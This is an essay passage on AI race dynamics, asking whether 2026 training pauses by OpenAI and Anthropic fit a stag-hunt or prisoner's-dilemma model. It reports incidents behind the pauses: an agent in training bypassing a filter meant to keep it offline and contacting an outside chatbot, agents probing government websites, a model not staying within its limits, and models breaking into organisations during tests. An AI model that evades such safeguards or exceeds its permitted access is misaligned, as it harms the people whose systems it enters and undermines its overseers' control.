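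The next pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that training run. OpenAI also said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved a model planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

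At the end of August, Anthropic said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

Neither company made its pause depend on what its rivals did. One explanation is that the danger to each company had grown large enough that pausing was in its own interest. An AI that breaks into other people's computers can expose its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and it might attack the developer's own systems next. In the RAND model of two racing countries, a large enough shared harm turns the race into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does too. But these companies held back without any assurance that their rivals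 would, so the danger to themselves may have seemed large enough to justify pausing alone. They may also have cared about the people their systems could harm.

The pauses are weaker evidence against a prisoner's dilemma than they look. The August pause was short, and OpenAI began releasing its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it may have lost little ground. A company also gives up less by pausing if its model isn't fit to sell. Both companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, whereas the models of AI races are mostly about whether companies take enough care beforehand, when the danger is uncertain and a rival may be only weeks behind.

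OpenAI has said that it will resume the training it paused in September only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the incident that led to the pause. If rivals pull clearly ahead before the safeguards are ready, OpenAI will have to choose between keeping its promise and catching up.
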